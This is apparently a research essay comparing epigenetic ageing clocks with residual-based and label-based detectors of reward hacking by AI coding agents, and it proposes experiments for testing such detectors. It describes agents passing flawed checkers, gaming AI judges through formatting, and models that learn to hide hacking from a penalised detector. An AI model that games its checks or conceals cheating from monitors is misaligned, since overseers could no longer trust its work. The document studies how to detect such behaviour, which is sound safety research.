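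A detector that models normal behaviour has the same problem, because runs with unnoticed misbehaviour would end up in its trusted data. The objection therefore counts against any design that relies on people to recognise misbehaviour, including most of the alternatives to retargeting.

The better response is to use outcomes that do not depend on a reviewer's insight. A death appears in the records even if no doctor understood what was wrong. For AI systems, the nearest equivalents are consequences such as a program failing in use or a user discovering that their data is gone. These arrive late, and some harms may never be traced to the system that caused them.

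Researchers can also create misbehaviour deliberately, so that they know which runs contain it even when it is well hidden. Terminal-Wrench does this by instructing agents to hack. This makes the labels much more complete, but an agent following an instruction may behave differently from one that is trying not to get caught.

### Winning by construction

A model trained to predict an outcome ought to predict it better than a model trained on something else. Reviewers raised this point about *The (Limited?) Utility of Brain Age as a Biomarker*, in which models trained on fluid cognition captured variation that brain age missed. One wrote that such a model will "by construction" explain more of the variation in cognition, and that a fair comparison would need a separate measure of cognition for validation.

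The researchers accepted the point and said they had not meant to propose the cognition model as a replacement. They used it to estimate an upper limit on what brain age could capture from the same scans, so that the gap between the two models would show how much brain age was missing. A retargeted model is useful for this comparison even to someone who doesn't intend to deploy it. If the retargeted model predicts the outcome well and the residual predicts it poorly, the problem lies in the training target. If neither predicts the outcome, the inputs may not contain the information, or there may be too few labels to find it.

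The advantage holds by construction only on the training data, and only for models of the same form fitted without a penalty. On new cases, a model trained on a few dozen labels can easily do worse than a residual from a model trained on thousands of people.

Another reviewer was concerned that an index tailored to one outcome may not be much use for others, whereas brain age might be modestly useful for many, and added that this needs testing. The retargeted DNA clocks do reasonably well on outcomes they weren't trained on. Lu and colleagues trained GrimAge on deaths, but it also predicted heart disease and was associated with fat in the liver. Belsky and colleagues used no deaths in training DunedinPACE, so its association with mortality in other studies cannot be a result of how it was built.

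The AI evidence is weaker on this point. Belenky and colleagues kept the tasks in their test data separate from those in training, which rules out simple memorisation. But the training and test labels came from the same process, so the AUC of 0.947 measures how well the encoder reproduces that process's definition of a hack. A test on spontaneous hacks, or on harm that users reported, would come closer to the separate measure the reviewer asked for.

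### Using both designs together

An overseer does not have to choose between residuals and labels. One way to combine them is as follows:

1. Train a reference predictor on trusted runs, restricting its inputs so that it cannot learn to expect hacks.
2. Train a separate classifier on confirmed misbehaviour.
3. Send most of the runs that the classifier rates as suspicious to reviewers. Also send some runs that it rates as harmless but that have unusual residuals, and a few chosen at random.
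4. Add the reviewed cases to the classifier's training data, and remove any confirmed hacks from the reference predictor's data.

Reviewers check the random cases to find what both models miss, and the unusual residuals to find new kinds of misbehaviour. Even a weak signal can help with the second task. Suppose a new type of hack occurs in one run in 500 and reviewers have time for 50 extra runs. The table shows their chance of finding at least one example, assuming they recognise the hack when they see it.

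| How the 50 runs are chosen | Share containing the new hack | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.2% | 10% |
| By a signal that doubles the rate | 0.4% | 18% |
| By a signal that raises the rate tenfold | 2% | 64% |

Once reviewers have one example, they can search for others like it and train the classifier on them. Sheahan describes a procedure that already does part of this, using worsening mood in place of the residual and AI judges in place of the reviewers.

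This works only if the overseer keeps the two models separate. If the overseer gave the reference predictor the classifier's output as an input, it could start to predict the hacks, as Predictor B did.

They also need to make different mistakes. Belenky and colleagues combined their encoder with the version trained without reasoning. Of 167 hacks, the full encoder caught 143, and the other version added only seven while raising 43 false alarms that the full encoder had avoided. Both were trained on the same labels, and the full encoder already caught nearly everything the other version could detect. A residual from a model that wasn't trained on those labels is more likely to catch hacks that the full encoder misses, but nobody appears to have tried it on these transcripts.

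## How to test whether a deviation carries information

Ageing researchers have several ways to check whether a clock's residual carries information about health, and most of these can be adapted to AI detectors.

### Prediction beyond chronological age

Old people die sooner than young people, so any score that rises with age will predict deaths, and a useful score has to predict them better than age alone. Fong, Denisov and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *LinAge2* for several ageing clocks, including their own, which combines 60 clinical measurements. They trained LinAge2 on the 1999–2000 wave of a national American health survey and tested it on the 2001–2002 wave. The table gives the AUC for death within 20 years among 1,065 people in the second wave.

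| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| LinAge2 | 0.844 |
| GrimAge version 2 | 0.823 |
| Hannum's clock | 0.798 |
| Chronological age | 0.793 |
| PhenoAge (from DNA) | 0.786 |
| Horvath's clock | 0.778 |

Horvath's clock, Hannum's clock and PhenoAge did not differ significantly from chronological age. LinAge2 had some advantage because its training data came from the same survey.

This comparison treats each clock as a replacement for chronological age, which can hide useful information. In the two-input model, X1 alone predicts biological age with a typical error of four years (the standard deviation of its noise), compared with three for chronological age, even though X1's residual correlates 0.6 with the hidden deviation. Adding 36% of that residual to chronological age reduces the typical error to 2.4 years. A fairer test is whether adding the residual to chronological age improves the prediction.

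Mavrommatis and colleagues ran this kind of test with 14 clocks. Their baseline model predicted death within ten years from age, sex, body mass index, smoking, alcohol, education and neighbourhood deprivation, with an AUC of 0.851. Adding GrimAge version 2, the strongest predictor of mortality in the study, raised the AUC only to 0.865, even though the clock's hazard ratio for death was 1.54 per standard deviation and highly significant. A measure can therefore be strongly associated with death and still add little to what a doctor already knows.

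### Confounders and independent cohorts

Mavrommatis and colleagues also tested each clock against 174 diseases that participants developed after giving blood. The table shows how many diseases each clock predicted after correction for the number of tests. Both columns account for estimated blood-cell proportions.

| Clock | Adjusted for age and sex | Also adjusted for lifestyle and social factors |
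|---|---|---|
| Horvath | 17 | 1 |
| Hannum | 29 | 1 |
| PhenoAge | 54 | 22 |
| DunedinPACE | 72 | 33 |
| GrimAge version 2 | 72 | 37 |

Almost all the associations for the two early clocks disappeared. This does not prove they were spurious, because if smoking speeds up ageing and ageing causes disease, adjusting for smoking removes part of the signal the clock is supposed to detect. But a doctor can ask whether a patient smokes, so the second column is the better guide to what a blood test would add.

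A result from one cohort may not hold in another, so researchers repeat these tests elsewhere. Fong and colleagues say their results for Horvath's clock, Hannum's clock, PhenoAge and GrimAge agree with earlier findings on 490 people in Ireland. In *Longitudinal changes in epigenetic clocks predict survival in the InCHIANTI cohort*, Kuo, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested seven clocks on 699 Italians, 396 of whom died over 24 years. The hazard ratio for death per standard deviation of the first reading was 1.38 for both versions of GrimAge, 1.23 for DunedinPACE, 1.22 for PhenoAge and 1.12 for Hannum's clock. For Horvath's clock it was 1.06, which was not significant.

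The PhenoAge result is less independent than it looks, because Levine and colleagues trained its methylation part on participants in the same Italian study.

### Repeatability and change within a person

If a laboratory tests the same blood sample twice and gets two different deviations, at least one of them is partly noise. Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) report in *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* that repeat readings from the original clocks can differ by 0.9 to 2.4 years. Their group rebuilt the clocks to average out noise across many methylation sites, which reduced the typical difference to between 0.3 and 0.8 years. Repeatability alone is weak evidence that a deviation carries information about ageing, because a clock that measured people's height would also give repeatable readings.

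Deviations also change over longer periods. *Tracking the Epigenetic Clock Across the Human Life Course* compared repeated samples in six groups of people. The correlation between people's deviations on Horvath's clock at two visits ranged from 0.22 to 0.82, and was higher when the visits were closer together. A low correlation could mean that people's health changed or that the readings were noisy. Samples taken a few days apart can help separate the two.

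Kuo and colleagues tested whether such changes predict death, using two or three samples from each person taken over up to 15 years. On their own, the rates of change predicted mortality for only two of the seven clocks. After they adjusted for the first reading, faster increases predicted higher mortality for most clocks. They suggest that regression to the mean had hidden the association. If noise makes someone's first reading three years too high, the next reading will probably be lower, and the person will seem to have aged slowly. Consistent with this, people with high first readings tended to have slower increases, with correlations of −0.20 to −0.49.

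Kuo and colleagues conclude that changes in the clocks reflect changes in health, but measurement noise could produce much the same pattern. The first reading and the rate of change together determine the later reading, so the combined model effectively has two noisy measurements of each person instead of one. Even if everybody's true deviation stayed constant, the second measurement would improve the prediction, and the rate of change would appear to matter. The results were similar with less noisy versions of the clocks, which counts against this explanation, but those versions reduce laboratory noise, not ordinary fluctuations in a person's blood. Everyone in the analysis also had to live long enough to give a second sample, so the study can't show whether the clocks would have detected a rapid decline before an early death.

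### Response to harm and treatment

A score that tracks health should get worse when health does. Borrus and colleagues applied 12 clocks to blood taken before and after major surgery, cancer treatment and COVID-19 infection. Clocks trained on mortality or the pace of ageing rose significantly in 16 of 18 tests, and clocks trained on chronological age in 3 of 18. Reducing noise also helped. The more repeatable clocks rose significantly in 12 of 18 tests, and the others in 7 of 18. Some of these changes came from shifts in the mix of blood cells, which accounted for about three-quarters of the typical effect of surgery but almost none of the effect of infection.

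Borrus and colleagues then re-examined three small trials in which a single clock had appeared to show that a diet, supplement or lifestyle programme made people biologically younger. They calculated 11 more clocks for each trial, and none fell significantly. In a trial of folic acid and vitamin B12, ten of the 11 rose. If a treatment does nothing and researchers try 12 independent clocks, there is a 46% chance that at least one gives a significant result at the 5% level. Real clocks are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but choosing a clock after seeing the results is still risky.

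Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues (2026), in *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans*, compared 16 clocks across 51 interventions. DunedinPACE fell significantly in 16 interventions and rose in one, while the original clocks for chronological age showed no clear trend. The average changes were small, at about 0.09 standard deviations for the most responsive clocks, or less than half a year on a clock such as PhenoAge. *Turning back time*, a review of human trials, found that GrimAge, DunedinPACE and PhenoAge each responded in 33% to 38% of the interventions in which researchers measured them.

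### Why a lower score may not mean a longer life

People who use oxygen at home die sooner than people who do not, but taking away the oxygen would not help them. Similarly, an aging clock can predict death very well without being a good measure of whether a treatment prolongs life.

*Methylation clocks for evaluation of anti-aging interventions* (Mitteldorf, 2025) argues that this is a serious problem for methylation clocks. Some methylation changes may harm the body, for instance by increasing inflammation. Others may be the body's way of increasing repair as damage accumulates. Both kinds would be more common in old and sick people, so a clock would count both as ageing. A drug that suppressed repair would then lower the clock's score and probably shorten life.

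Mitteldorf's main example is GrimAge, which relies heavily on methylation changes linked to smoking. He conjectures that many of these changes reflect attempts to repair the lungs. A treatment could lower the score by healing the lungs, so that they need less repair, or by switching off the repair while leaving the damage, and no one could tell which from the score alone.

Mitteldorf believes that evolution has partly programmed the body to age. Most biologists reject this, but he argues that the problem is worse on their view. If ageing is not programmed, he reasons, methylation changes that occur consistently across people must be responses to damage, and a treatment that reverses them is probably harmful.

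One reply is that many of the changes are random, neither harmful nor protective, as Tong and colleagues' simulations suggest. Mitteldorf objects that those simulations took the direction and average speed of each site's drift from real data, so only the timing was random. He tried to build a clock from 587 sites that drifted in different directions in different people, but its output correlated only 0.38 with age. Even if the drift is random, that gives little reason to think reversing it would prolong life.

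Another reply is to separate harmful changes from protective ones. Ying and colleagues tried this with Mendelian randomisation, which *Methods for analysing wildlife DNA methylation data* compares to a randomised trial. People inherit genetic variants more or less at random, so if a variant that alters methylation at a site also affects health, the methylation may be the cause. *Alcohol and aging* describes two of the resulting clocks. DamAge uses 1,090 sites where the changes appear harmful, and AdaptAge uses 1,000 where they appear protective.

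This is a promising answer, but the evidence so far is weak. Mavrommatis and colleagues found no significant association between AdaptAge and mortality, and after full adjustment DamAge predicted only two diseases and AdaptAge only one. Sehgal and colleagues found that most interventions lowered both clocks, which they interpret as a general slowing of biological change. But if AdaptAge measures protection, a fall in it is what Mitteldorf warns about.

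Genetic evidence also suggests that some causes of ill health raise GrimAge. *Genome-wide association studies identify 137 genetic loci for DNA methylation biomarkers* estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in body mass index adds 0.76 years. But if excess weight caused damage, a repair response would rise too, so this does not refute Mitteldorf. Settling the question would require blood samples from before and after a treatment known to prolong life. As Borrus and colleagues point out, no anti-ageing treatment has yet been definitively shown to extend human lifespan.

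### The same tests for an AI detector

The table gives a counterpart for each test, using the coding agent as the example.

| Test of an ageing clock | Test of a detector |
|---|---|
| Prediction of death beyond age | Detection of confirmed hacks beyond what the test score alone reveals |
| Independent cohorts | Agents, tasks and kinds of hack that played no part in the design |
| Adjustment for confounders | Comparison of runs on the same task and of similar length |
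| Repeatability | Agreement between reference predictors trained from different random starts |
| Change within a person | Change between successive versions of one agent |
| Response to treatment | Change when the overseer closes a loophole and the agent repeats the task |

The first test requires confirmed hacks that the detector's designers have not used to choose its inputs, settings or thresholds. It also requires a baseline. If very high test scores are already suspicious, the detector has to do better than a rule that flags them.

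An overseer can review only a limited number of false alarms, so the most useful measure is the share of hacks caught at a fixed false-alarm rate. The AUC can overstate how well a detector would work in practice. In the earlier example, removing the noise from X1 gave an AUC of 0.88, but with a threshold that flags 1% of healthy people, that predictor would catch only 25% of the sick ones. X1 with its noise would catch 9%, and the version with the best weights on both inputs would catch 4%.

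Even if a score predicts hacking, training a model to lower it may not reduce hacking. As with the distance penalty that Miao and colleagues used, the model could instead learn to hide its hacking better. Developers need separate evidence, such as a secret set of tests, to tell which happened.

### Predicting hacks before they appear

Most tests of detectors of AI misbehaviour use misbehaviour that has already happened. Researchers at EleutherAI instead trained a language model, GPT-OSS-20b, on examples of cheating at coding problems and tried to predict, early in training, which other kinds of cheating it would eventually use in more than 10% of its attempts.

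The model rarely cheated at first, so the researchers had to estimate very small probabilities:

1. They trained a copy of the model on cheating solutions without any written reasoning.
2. They had the copy write reasoning for the same problems, and used the opening words to start the original model's reasoning.
3. They counted how often the original model went on to cheat, and corrected for how unlikely it was to have written those opening words itself.
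4. They repeated this at several points in training and used the trend as the prediction.

Cheating became common in six of the 16 cases. The AUC was 0.90 at the earliest cut-off and 1.00 at the next. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave AUCs of only 0.27 and 0.52.

A perfect ranking of 16 cases is very unlikely to be luck, but EleutherAI warns that the task was too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from a control model trained on ordinary data, so the method mostly had to tell a model that was learning to cheat from one that was not. Only two negative cases came from the model trained to cheat, and a random ranking would place both below that model's six positive cases about one time in 28.

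The estimated probabilities were also 100 to 100,000 times too low early in training. Most of the early exploits seemed accidental and came after harmless reasoning, whereas the method was designed to detect deliberate cheating. The researchers used ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and they trained the copy on the same kinds of cheating they wanted to predict. The experiment therefore can't show whether the method would give warning of an unknown hack.

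### Changing the answer to see whether the score holds

An overseer can also intervene directly. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* describes a method for language models trained to score well with an AI judge. The method rewrites an answer several times, changing only its format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. It also paraphrases or condenses the content while keeping the format. The method flags the answer if the judge's score depends much more on format than on content.

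In one example, a repetitive answer full of headings and bullet points received 8.2 out of 10 from the judge but only 5.1 from people. Changing the format lowered the judge's score, while changing the content raised it slightly. Rewriting the answer therefore shows that its format raised the score, whereas a residual could show only that the score was surprisingly high.

The researchers combined this test with two other detectors and tried the combination on 1,200 human-labelled answers, about 17% of which gamed the judge. It caught 79% of those, and 74% of its alarms were correct. The false-alarm rate was 6.2%, so if only 1% of answers gamed the judge, about 11% of alarms would be correct. Performance fell only slightly with a different judge, or with kinds of rewriting not used to set the threshold. The same thresholds also worked on two other families of language model.

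The method's main weakness is that it detects only exploits that the rewriting disturbs. The stress test alone caught 76% of gaming that depended on format, but only 12% to 18% of confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations. A detector that tracked agreement between the judge and human raters caught 67% to 71% of those, but it needs human ratings.

### An experiment on fit and detection

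None of these studies shows how detection changes as the reference predictor improves. An experiment on coding agents could test this directly. It should start with task difficulty as the proxy target rather than the test result, because cheating changes the test result. Difficulty is a closer equivalent of age, and should be recorded in advance as, say, the time human programmers usually need. An agent that cheats may do less work, so its transcript should look as if it came from an easier task.

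1. Several agents attempt a large set of coding problems. Each problem has a flawed checker and a secure one, as in EleutherAI's experiment, and a solution that passes only the flawed checker counts as a hack.
2. The researchers train a reference predictor on honest runs to estimate each task's difficulty from the transcript. The residual is predicted minus recorded difficulty, so hacks should have negative residuals.
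3. They vary the data, the capacity and the inputs separately. For data, they change the number of honest runs and then, with the total fixed, the share of hacks mixed in. For capacity, they change the size of the model or the penalty on its weights. For inputs, they first make the transcript measurements less noisy and then, in a separate comparison, add the task description.
4. For each version, they measure the typical error on new honest runs and on new unscreened runs. They also measure the share of withheld hacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.
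5. They plot detection against fit, with a separate curve for each kind of change.

The task description is a proxy-only feature, because it helps to predict difficulty but contains nothing about how the agent behaved. The table uses invented numbers to show what could happen. Difficulty is on a scale of 0 to 100, hacks make a task look eight points easier, and the errors follow a bell curve.

| Reference predictor | Typical error on honest runs | Average shift for hacks | Hacks caught at 1% false alarms |
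|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 4.0 | −8.0 | 37% |
| Transcript with less noise | 2.4 | −8.0 | 84% |
| Transcript and task description | 2.4 | −2.9 | 13% |
| Transcript only, with hacks in the training data | 4.0 | −2.0 | 3% |

If the reference model fits better because it removes noise, detection should improve as the model's error falls. If it fits better because it uses proxy-only features, detection should get worse. Researchers could confirm the second explanation by removing the task description, which should restore detection because the transcript still contains the evidence.

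Contamination should instead make the curve almost vertical, because detection would drop while the error on honest runs hardly changed. On unscreened runs, the contaminated predictor might even seem more accurate, because it has learned the difficulty of the tasks that agents tend to cheat on. Detection should also drop most for the kinds of hack in the training data.

Increasing the reference model's capacity could have several effects at once, so detection might improve at first and then worsen. If the decline disappears when the researchers repeat the test on carefully screened data, contamination was probably the cause. If it remains, the model may be relying more on features that predict difficulty but carry no information about cheating.

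The researchers should then repeat the experiment with the test result as the proxy target. If hacks are equally common at every level of difficulty, adding the task description should now improve detection, because it accounts for some honest failures and leaves the effect of cheating in the residual. If the same input worsened detection in the earlier experiment but improves it in this one, that would be strong evidence that the relation between the hidden property and the proxy target matters more than accuracy alone.

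### Choosing a setting without flattering it

The detection rate at the highest point of one of these curves usually overstates the share of hacks that setting will catch in the long run, though choosing the setting is still reasonable. Suppose 20 settings each catch 50% of hacks in the long run, and an analyst tests them on 50 hacks. If their errors are independent, the best setting will appear to catch about 63% by chance. With 500 hacks, it would appear to catch about 54%. Settings tested on the same hacks make similar errors, so the exaggeration would usually be smaller, but it would not disappear.

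Evaluators should choose the setting using one group of confirmed hacks and report its performance on another. The two groups should contain different tasks, agents and, if possible, kinds of hack, because near-copies of the same run could otherwise appear in both.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) followed part of this advice in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, an earlier version of the work on stress tests. They had expert labels for 2,156 episodes and used their own six detectors to label another 13,091, counting an episode as a hack if at least three detectors agreed. Because scoring the detectors against their own labels would be circular, they calculated accuracy only on the expert-labelled episodes. But they also used those episodes to choose the detection thresholds by cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data for checking.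 This prevents a threshold from being judged on the episodes used to fit it, but the best of several validation scores still tends to be slightly too high. Testing on a final group of episodes, left untouched until the thresholds were fixed, would remove that bias.
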